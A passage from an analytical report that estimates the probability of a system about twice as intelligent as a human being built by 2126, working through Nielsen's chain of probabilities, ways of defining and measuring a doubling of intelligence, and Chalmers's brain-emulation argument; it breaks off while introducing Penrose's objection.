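# The probability that a system of about twice human intelligence is built within a century

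## The question and a first calculation

Estimating the probability that someone will build a system about twice as intelligent as a human by 2126 requires a long-range technology forecast. People have made forecasts of this kind since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built before 2000. A twice-human system might be a computer program, a detailed copy of a brain that its makers then improved, or something nobody has thought of yet. "Twice as intelligent" is hard to define, but for a first calculation it is enough that the system would be clearly beyond human ability.

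People usually estimate this probability because the stakes are large. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that brains that could be copied like software might have an immense economic effect, and that events on that scale deserve study even if they are unlikely. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued similarly that even a small chance of machines designing still better machines makes it worth asking what forms this process might take and whether anyone can influence it.

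Michael Nielsen wrote *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011) to see whether anyone could defend a very low probability. Someone who calls the whole idea nonsense is asserting such a probability, even if they never state one.

A decision-maker who hears that the probability is "20 percent" learns little about whether any particular action would change the odds, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI roughly as defence planners treat forecasts of war, which can merit a plan even if it looks improbable.

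### Degrees of belief and chains of events

The probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, or ought to be, that the event will happen, because we can't repeat the next century many times and count the results. One standard way to measure a degree of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers at length, is to ask what price the person considers fair for a bet. For example, a ticket could pay one dollar if a twice-human system exists by 2126 and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell that ticket at 20 cents has a degree of belief of 0.2, or 20%.

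Nobody has to place the bet, so the price only has to look fair. But a person's prices also have to be consistent with each other. If the same person sold a ticket on "exists by 2126" for 20 cents and one on "does not exist by 2126" for 70 cents, a buyer could take both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happened. People whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability are safe from guaranteed losses of this sort.

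The most important rule here concerns conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A). Now suppose that B cannot happen unless A does. Then "A and B" is just B, and P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A). Add an event C that cannot happen unless B does, and the same step again gives the chain rule for three events in order:

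P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

A probability that someone reaches this way, by multiplying the conditional probabilities of steps that must all succeed, is a chain estimate.

Many chains of argument on this subject start from brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular or typical brain as well as its outward behaviour. Its makers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out how each small part responds to its neighbours from moment to moment, and run the result as software.

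*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between workings and behaviour with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, while a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

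As an example of the chain rule, let A be the event that someone scans a human brain in enough detail by 2126, B that someone turns such a scan into a working emulation by then, and C that someone improves an emulation until it is twice as capable as a person, also by 2126. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 futures look equally plausible today, and that A happens in 500 of them, B in 200 of those 500, and C in 100 of those 200. The three factors are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.1. C happens in only a tenth of all the futures, but its factor is 0.5 because it is calculated only from the futures in which an emulation already works. Lowering that factor because the scanning might fail would count the same failure twice.

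Emulation is a popular first link because it needs only a good enough copy of a brain, with no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the builders would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which it changes state, and that they could get both without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. They also thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI research in 2008 had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

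Chalmers's first argument for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be an AI of at least roughly human level. Chalmers added that the argument does not establish much more than that. Past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent, so reaching twice human intelligence needs a further step.

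### Nielsen's numbers

Nielsen's essay, posted on 12 January 2011, uses a broader chain of events that leaves open how anyone would build the first machine. The events come from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, that this intelligence would speed up progress and create still greater intelligence on a shorter timescale, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

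Vinge expected the breakthrough between 2005 and 2030, a window that still has four years to run. The hundred years are Nielsen's stipulation, and run to about 2111. Vinge also had more than computers in mind, listing networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Nielsen kept only the computers:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
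- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and the result is soon computers far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world so thoroughly that a "post-human era" begins. C is the Singularity of the essay's title.

Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could hold at each step, instead of arguing for one value. The low end belongs to a hypothetical sceptic, who is pessimistic only in the sense of doubting that such a system will be built, and the high end to a hypothetical enthusiast. Both are reasonable in that they admit how little anyone understands about brains and machine intelligence, and allow for the well-documented human tendency to be overconfident.

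Nielsen's range for the probability of A is 0.1 to 0.9. A sceptic might well say 0.2, but Nielsen would have trouble taking 0.01 seriously, since it would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computing, and nobody had one. There are arguments against machine intelligence, such as Roger Penrose's suggestion that thought may depend on quantum effects, but Nielsen answers that most of their proponents would admit to being unsure of some of the steps. The range stops at 0.9 because 0.99 would require near certainty that no unknown bottleneck lies ahead, such as a physical effect in the brain that is extraordinarily hard to engineer. Civilisation might also suffer a major regression. Nielsen gives this a probability of at least a few percent over a century, since nearly all past civilisations lasted no more than a few hundred years.

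I also estimate the probability of B given A at 0.1 to 0.9, for similar reasons. To go much above 0.9, we would have to ignore possible obstacles to self-improvement that nobody yet understands. An estimate much below 0.1 would be justified only if we knew why self-improvement must fail.

The essay gives a range of 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B, but doesn't argue for it. When a reader pressed the point in the comments, Nielsen gave the sceptic's case, which was that self-bootstrapped machines might take no interest in human affairs, or might make theoretical discoveries very quickly when a lack of theory was never the main thing holding civilisation back. Nielsen did not find either point especially compelling, and was willing to raise the bottom of the final range from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is the result of raising the minimum for C given B to 0.5.

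The essay also has a set of narrower, "moderate" ranges. Multiplying the low ends together and then the high ends gives these results:

| Step | Full range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: human-level computers within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A: rapid self-improvement | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B: transformation of the world | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| **All three steps** | **0.2% to 73%** | **1% to 51%** |
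| **A and B only** | **1% to 81%** | **4% to 64%** |

The low end of the range, 0.2%, comes from taking the most doubtful reasonable value at every step, and the high end, 73%, from taking the most hopeful. Nielsen regards both positions as extreme, and the range is not an error bar around a best guess of 37%. The bounds used at each step, such as 0.1, are judgements about where a person would be more confident than their knowledge justifies, not results from a survey or experiment. Nielsen was struck by how high the bottom figure is. One in 500 is unlikely, but it is far from the "complete tosh" that some of Nielsen's acquaintances were sure of, and reaching it requires being about as doubtful as is reasonable at all three steps.

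Several readers complained that the equation left out nuclear war, solar flares and limits on energy. Nielsen replied, correctly, that the equation already covers them. An interruption (a catastrophe, lasting ban or collapse that stops the work altogether) has no factor of its own because it is one of the ways A, B or C can fail. The three numbers should therefore already account for it, though people may forget to include it when they estimate them.

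### Two steps instead of three

A twice-human system can be built whether or not the world becomes unrecognisable, so the last row of the table, which drops C, is closer to the question. But that row still includes B, which is a much stronger condition than a doubling. B requires the machines to do the improving themselves, quickly and repeatedly, until they are far beyond people. If engineers spent forty years improving a human-level machine to twice that level, they would have a twice-human system without B.

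The probability of a computer twice as intelligent as a person is therefore at least P(B). It is at most P(A), because such a computer also has at least human intelligence. Nielsen's lowest numbers put this probability between 1% and 10%, and the highest put it between 81% and 90%. With the moderate ranges, the low end gives 4% to 20% and the high end gives 64% to 80%. Any chance of reaching twice-human intelligence without computers, by one of Vinge's other routes, would add to these probabilities.

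Nielsen's figures date from 2011, and opinion about step A has moved since. Chalmers, writing a year before Nielsen, put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel now gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the panel's definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This forecast matches step A only loosely, because the definition leaves out physical work and the deadline falls before 2111, but 80% is the top of Nielsen's moderate range for A.

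Step B has not settled in the same way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies.

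With 0.8 for A and Nielsen's full range for B, the two-step probability runs from 8% to 72%. Including a doubling by slower means could raise it to 80% at most. Among people who accept the panel's 80%, almost all the remaining disagreement is therefore about what happens after machines reach human level.

People who work with such figures tend towards one of three positions. Some think a twice-human system is likely, because they see no good reason for progress to stall at or just above the human level. Others think it is unlikely, often because they count more things that have to go right than Nielsen did. Critics object that splitting any event into more steps lowers the estimate of its probability. Nielsen holds the third position, which allows either view but rejects near-certainty in both directions. He argues against people who dismiss the idea outright that no one can justify a figure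 near zero without an insight into brains and machines that nobody yet has.

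## What "twice human intelligence" could mean

Nielsen could leave "twice as intelligent" vague because a doubling falls somewhere between steps A and B. Anyone who wants a single probability for a doubling has to define it. An IQ of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of the average person, who scores 100, because an IQ score shows how a person compares with other people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence.

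### Why IQ 200 is not twice IQ 100

The first IQ scores were ratios. In 1912 the psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, and testers later multiplied the result by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. The ratio doesn't work for adults, because a forty-year-old who performs like a typical eighty-year-old isn't unusually intelligent.

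Modern testers instead give the questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About 2% of people score above 130. A score of 200 would be 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

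Even a trustworthy score of 200 would not mean "twice as intelligent". Someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, as Haier pointed out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014). Inches and grams are ratio scales, on which zero means none and 100 units are twice 50. IQ has no such zero. OnlineStatBook's *Levels of Measurement* explains that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as 40, because the position of zero is a historical accident. If zero were ten degrees higher, the same temperatures would be 70 and 30. Similarly, if testers had centred IQ on 50 and kept the same spread, today's 200 would be 150, or three times the average.

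The gaps between scores are also unreliable. Haier notes that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that IQ is at best an ordinal scale, which only ranks people, like finishing places in a race.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to build a better scale from scratch in 2007. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes their proposal, a single number for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

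intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected success in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. This scale has a true zero, and ratios on it make formal sense. However, the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent score as optimal. The scale also has a maximum, so if people already scored more than half of it, nothing could be twice as intelligent as a person. Nobody can check whether they do, because no general method exists for computing K. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the measure only as a hypothetical continuum and relies on a verbal description of superintelligence instead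 of a threshold.

### Is the question empty?

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, sees a more basic problem than the missing zero. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody has scientific evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly expects machines to be similarly uneven. Machines as a class already outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

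Some philosophers share the doubt. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites Nunn and Prinz as critics of the concept of general intelligence, and Dreyfus, Lucas and Plotnitsky as critics of the idea that machines will acquire much of it. Thorstad has some sympathy with them but grants the concept for the sake of argument, since many AI researchers are happy to use it. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, argued against Chalmers that without a quantitative measure, nobody could tell human-level AI from the higher grades he calls AI+ and AI++.

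People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise much of their performance with a general factor, known as *g*. Chalmers accepts that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems. Without them, any overall score is a weighted average, and somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a system is four times as good as a person at calculation and half as good at dealing with people. It scores 2.25 times the human level if the two abilities are weighted equally, but only 1.2 times if calculation gets a fifth of the weight. No experiment could show which weights are correct, so even someone who knew everything that will happen by 2126 could not say whether this system was "twice as intelligent".

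Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing "intelligence" with a specific capacity that people can compare between systems, such as programming ability. If that capacity has a sensible unit, then it either doubles or doesn't. Kelly's essay conflates the claim that comparing people and machines is meaningless with the claim that no single machine will outdo us at everything. The second claim is a forecast, and a machine that beat people at every mental task would prove it wrong. We wouldn't need to decide how much each ability counts, because a system that is ahead on every dimension is ahead under any weighting.

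Kelly's own list of possible minds starts with one like a human mind but faster, which he calls "the easiest AI mind to imagine". Its speed is easy to double, so the objection succeeds against the bare phrase "twice as intelligent" but not against a question that specifies what must double.

### Four measures

At least four measures allow a doubling or something close to it. Once builders have a system that matches a person in all areas, speed is probably the easiest to double, followed by output, then task length, and finally quality.

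By the speed measure, a system has twice human intelligence if it does what a person does in half the time, even if the results are no better. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Haier discusses, wanted to replace intelligence scores with response times in milliseconds because time has a true zero. Speed is easy to measure, but someone must first establish that the system's mind is equivalent to a human one, which is much harder.

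Once a human-level artificial mind exists, its makers might need only faster hardware to double its speed, but many people would not call the result more intelligent. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence. Vinge asked in a 1993 paper whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Still, a scientist who could fit ten years of thinking into five would have an advantage over equally able rivals.

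A definition based on output also includes cost. The system has to deliver the work of two experts for what one expert costs, so a system that runs at double speed but costs ten salaries fails. Employers or economists could check this by asking judges to compare finished work without knowing who produced it, and then adding up the costs. The standard is easy to meet in a narrow field. For example, a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic of a roomful of clerks. A serious version would have to cover many whole occupations.

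Output can also grow without any gain in the quality of thought. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI as productive as a leading AI project would be if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and came in 30 copies each. The extra speed and copies multiply the labour by 900, but no programmer is better than the best one already there.

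Task length is a measure from the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* explains that a system with a 50% time horizon of one day succeeds, on average, at half the tasks that take people a day. The baseline for a twice-human system has to be a person, because otherwise any AI whose horizon grew from one hour to two would qualify. If an expert working alone succeeds half the time at projects that usually take six months, the system would have to succeed half the time at projects that usually take a year.

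Running more copies of a system, or running it faster, does not guarantee that it can handle tasks twice as long. If the chance of a ruinous mistake is the same in every hour of work, someone who succeeds at half of six-month tasks will succeed at only a quarter of year-long tasks (0.5 × 0.5). To succeed at half of the year-long tasks, they would have to halve their rate of ruinous mistakes. Doubling task length is therefore a real gain in reliability, although a system could achieve some of that gain on long, dull tasks by not getting tired.

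The weakness of this measure is that it is hard to check, because people have to do the tasks first. AI Futures Project points out that the cost of building tests rises exponentially as the tasks get longer, and that the people who set the human times for METR's longer tasks seem to have been more skilled. One of its forecasters is unsure whether full automation of coding would require a time horizon of one month or a hundred years.

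Quality is closest to what most people mean by intelligence. AI Futures Project calls a system superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. This definition compares gaps instead of totals, so it needs no true zero. A rise from 40 to 80 degrees is twice a rise from 40 to 60, no matter where the scale puts zero. But equal gaps must represent equal differences in ability all along the scale, which rules out IQ. The definition therefore requires measuring performance on actual tasks, and the result depends heavily on the choice of units.

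How much room a skill has for improvement can depend on the scale used to measure it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports results from a forecasting tournament that used a score on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, a lead of 0.12. A system with twice that lead over the superforecasters would score 0.01, which is almost perfect. A year later the superforecasters had reached 0.07, so nobody could beat them by 0.24. There is much more room for improvement when the lead is measured in days. The superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, a lead of at least 200 days. A system that did as well at 700 days as the superforecasters did at 300 would lead them by 400 days.

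Chalmers points out that anyone can turn a large increase into a small one by rescaling the measure, for instance by taking logarithms. This applies to one of Thorstad's arguments against explosive growth, which is that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Under the standard rating formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad is more convincing when he denies that a 33-million-fold increase in the number of transistors on the best chips between 1972 and 2022 made computers 33 million times more intelligent.

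Definitions also differ in how large a lead over humans they require. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also cites a long-running study of gifted young people, which split the top 1% by ability into quarters. About 3% of the top quarter later had tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. A lead over the best humans as large as the gap between those quarters would be valuable, but much easier to reach than the lead in AI Futures Project's definition. At the other extreme, Chalmers's AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

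In mathematics, forecasting and games, people can verify answers that they could not have found themselves. In strategy or philosophy, they would be judging a system more able than they are, and might have to wait years to see whether its advice worked. A system could easily meet the quality measure in a single field, as chess programs do, but probably not easily across virtually all cognitive tasks.

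### Same facts, different probabilities

Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still give very different probabilities if they define "twice human intelligence" differently. Suppose both give an 80% chance that someone builds a human-level system by 2126. If that happens, both think there is a 95% chance that a version running at twice human speed also exists by then, and a 25% chance of one that meets the AI Futures Project's quality measure. The first forecaster takes "twice human" to mean speed and answers 76% (0.8 × 0.95). The second takes it to mean quality and answers 20% (0.8 × 0.25).

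Definitions have a similar effect in real surveys. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

The choice of measure also narrows the ranges from Nielsen's numbers. The low end of the moderate ranges put the probability of a computer twice as intelligent as a person between 4% and 20%. The probability belongs near 20% if the measure is speed, because building a human-level machine is most of the task, but it could be much closer to 4% if the measure is quality. From here on, this report therefore names the measure for each probability of a twice-human system: speed, output, task length or quality. When an older source doesn't specify a measure, its figure can be matched only loosely to one of these four.

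## The case that it is likely

People who think a twice-human system is likely usually begin by arguing that the brain is a physical object that produces human intelligence, so a machine that does the same must be possible. This is often called the existence proof. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

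The comparison also shows the limits of an existence proof. People watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, so knowing that flight was possible didn't help them predict when they would achieve it. Birds didn't set an upper limit either, since aeroplanes soon flew faster than any bird. Human brains likewise don't indicate when a machine might match them, or set an upper limit on intelligence. They are evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible, because no known brain is twice as intelligent as a human's.

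A common next step is to argue that if something is possible and nothing blocks it, it will happen eventually. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls artificial superintelligence "just a matter of time" because there is no barrier in principle and no reason to assume that politics will prevent it. A critic replies there that the chance in any single decade is far below 1% unless evidence raises it. Both could be right, since even a 1% chance per decade adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years but only about 10% over a century (1 − 0.99^10). To reach 50% by 2126, the chance has to average almost 7% a decade. The critic's starting point looks too low, because the critic treats a decade with fast computers and a large research industry like any other. But people who expect success by 2126 still need evidence about the pace of progress, which the "matter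 of time" argument doesn't provide.

### What evolution adds

Moravec and Chalmers both try to draw a stronger conclusion from the existence proof by appealing to evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so they argue that engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom object that we can't infer from our own existence how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Whether it evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where it did. Other evidence can help, such as the separate evolution of fairly intelligent animals like octopuses. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and that it should still raise our confidence in human-level AI.

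They also estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, and the best supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would fall just short of the low end of the range. A more efficient search than natural selection would need less computing power, but they could not say whether it would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

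In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave evolution as a secondary argument. He relies mainly on brain emulation.

### The emulation argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
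4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He laid out the steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to say which premise they reject. About seven of his 26 commentators were thoroughly sceptical, and by his count only three of those engaged with the arguments in detail.

The first premise, that the brain is a machine, is widely accepted. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart and the liver do. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine has to hold that something outside the laws of nature affects what it does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but that is a much weaker claim. Doubts about whether minds are computable are a separate issue, because a built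 system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer.

The third premise is also fairly safe if "intelligent" describes what a system can do. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, and the four measures of a doubling also use only behaviour. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, describes a related dispute over whether a copy would have experiences. Some researchers think it would only if its components interacted physically as they do in a brain. That might require special brain-like chips, but a copy running on them would still be a built system.

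The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, for which Chalmers gives two reasons. The first is that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and the brain is made of physical processes. This is another argument from possibility, since simulating every particle in a brain would take far more computing power than anyone can foresee. The second reason is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living things, and Chalmers sees no limit to this progress. That does bear on timing, but Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries".

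Chalmers gave a rough schedule for brain emulation in his 2012 reply. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people could simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the overall layout of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He described these as seat-of-the-pants estimates based on conservative assumptions. Because the schedule runs to about 2300, a person can accept every premise of the emulation argument and still doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain by 2126.

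Neuroscientists are somewhat more hopeful about the date. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate for the first human brain emulation was about 2125. With a deadline of 2126, that gives the second premise a roughly even chance of being true. However, fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the idea.

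The median respondent also gave only about a 40% chance that the preserved structure of a brain would contain enough information for an emulation, even in theory. This weakens Chalmers's argument less than it seems to, because researchers could combine a still image of the brain with recordings from living brains if the image alone is not enough. Much of the survey concerned whether a preserved brain still holds a person's long-term memories, but the argument needs only a system with general human abilities, which could learn its own facts.

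### Defeaters and Chalmers's own figure

In the emulation argument, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters include wars, other disasters and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters are cases where people could build the system but don't want to, or where somebody prevents them. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, though he doubts that a ban could hold indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the system first.

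The condition "absent defeaters" makes Chalmers's conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Someone who is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2126 if nothing interferes, and who sees a 20% chance that something will interfere before then, should put the probability at 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Most of Chalmers's defeaters are what this report calls interruptions. A general loss of interest would have the same effect, even without a catastrophe or law.

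Chalmers's probability of over one-half for human-level AI before 2100 appears to allow for all of this, because he states it without the qualification. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see such a system before about 2040. He thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms. Since his cautious schedule for emulation ends in 2300, his confidence seems to rest largely on methods that don't copy a brain, such as machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubted that programmers would succeed by writing an intelligent program directly.

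### From AI to AI+

Human-level AI is not yet a twice-human system under any of the measures. Chalmers expects AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, within decades of the first human-level AI. People soon improve on almost every computer product, and he expects them to improve on AI too, provided that it came from a method its makers can extend.

Anyone who accepts AI but rejects AI+ has to explain why progress would stop there. Chalmers finds it unlikely that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the maximum. Drew McDermott, a thoroughly sceptical commentator, agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible.

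This is a good argument that some improvement is possible, but not that it will be large. A system could beat the best human by a small margin, and so count as AI+, without coming near a doubling in quality. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists reasons why AI might take a long time to go far beyond the human level. Training data may make it easier to improve within the human range than above it. An AI may also be brilliant at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, while real genius requires many skills together. The post also gives a reason why progress might be faster, which is that AI may improve itself.

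The case is much stronger if doubling human speed or output counts as doubling human intelligence. Chalmers points out that even if nothing could think better than we do, faster thinking and more copies would still greatly increase what machines could do. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which is a far larger gain than doubling one person's speed.

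### Several routes at once

Emulation is one of several possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only one has to work. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists five: AI, brain emulation, biological improvement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people. Bostrom argues that having several paths makes it more likely that at least one will lead to superintelligence.

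Of the five routes, brain implants and organisations of people look weak as separate ways to reach a twice-human system. According to *SRG 4*, the guide to the rest of the chapter, Bostrom thinks implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence because they carry serious health risks and have to compete with eyes, ears and hands that already work well. Organisations are not built systems in the sense used here. Neither are improved people, but they could build one. Bostrom thinks genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

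That leaves emulation, AI designed without copying a brain, and people made more intelligent who then build the system. Call their chances of producing a twice-human system by 2126 *a*, *b* and *c*. The simplest way to find the chance that at least one succeeds is to work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one doesn't change the odds for the others, the result is:

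P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose that intelligence is measured by speed, and that the chances of reaching twice the human level within a century are 30% through emulation, 50% through AI and 10% through improved people. These numbers are invented. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 31.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 68.5%. Someone can therefore think that no single route has more than a 50% chance and still believe that a twice-human system is likely.

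The argument's weak point is its assumption that the routes succeed or fail independently. If AI succeeds in 500 of 1,000 equally plausible futures, emulation in 300 and improved people in 100, the probability that at least one route succeeds could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50%, the same as for AI alone, if the other two routes succeed only in futures where AI also does, and 90% if no two routes ever succeed in the same future.

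| How the routes are related | At least one succeeds (speed) |
|---|---|
| No two succeed in the same future | 90% |
| Independent | 68.5% |
| Independent, except for a 20% chance of an interruption that stops all three | 64% |
| Other routes succeed only where AI does | 50% |

The third row keeps each route's overall chance the same. An interruption rules out success in 200 of the 1,000 futures, so all the successes fall in the other 800, where they overlap more. Emulation succeeds in 37.5% of those 800, AI in 62.5% and improved people in 12.5%. At least one route succeeds in 79.5% of the 800, or about 64% of all 1,000.

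A commenter on *SRG 4* objected to Bostrom that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". The objection is fair. War or economic collapse could stop every route, and both AI and emulation depend on cheap computing. Improved people would most likely build an AI or an emulation, so they add to the total only where they would succeed and ordinary people would have failed. Even if the routes are treated as independent, leaving out improved people lowers the estimate only from 68.5% to 65%. Investors who lost faith in AI might move their money to emulation, making that route more likely to succeed if AI fails, but this effect seems unlikely to outweigh everything the routes have in common.

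The routes may also share a final obstacle if the doubling has to be in quality. Suppose a route that achieves double speed has a 50% chance of also achieving double quality. If that chance is independent for each route, the three routes' probabilities fall to 15%, 25% and 5%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 39%. But if it depends on a single fact about how far intelligence can go beyond ours, either all the routes that achieve double speed also achieve double quality or none do, and the probability is half of 68.5%, or about 34%.

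## The case that it is unlikely, and the dispute over multiplying steps

People usually reach a low probability for a twice-human system in one of two ways. Some argue that no computer can do what a human mind does, so having a century rather than a decade makes no difference. Others accept that it is possible, but multiply together the probabilities of many things that all have to go right and get a tiny result.

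### Penrose and computable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not a computation. He starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which covers any set of mechanical rules able to handle elementary arithmetic. If the rules never contradict each other, there is a true statement they cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas had argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see the statement is true, and so cannot be following such rules.

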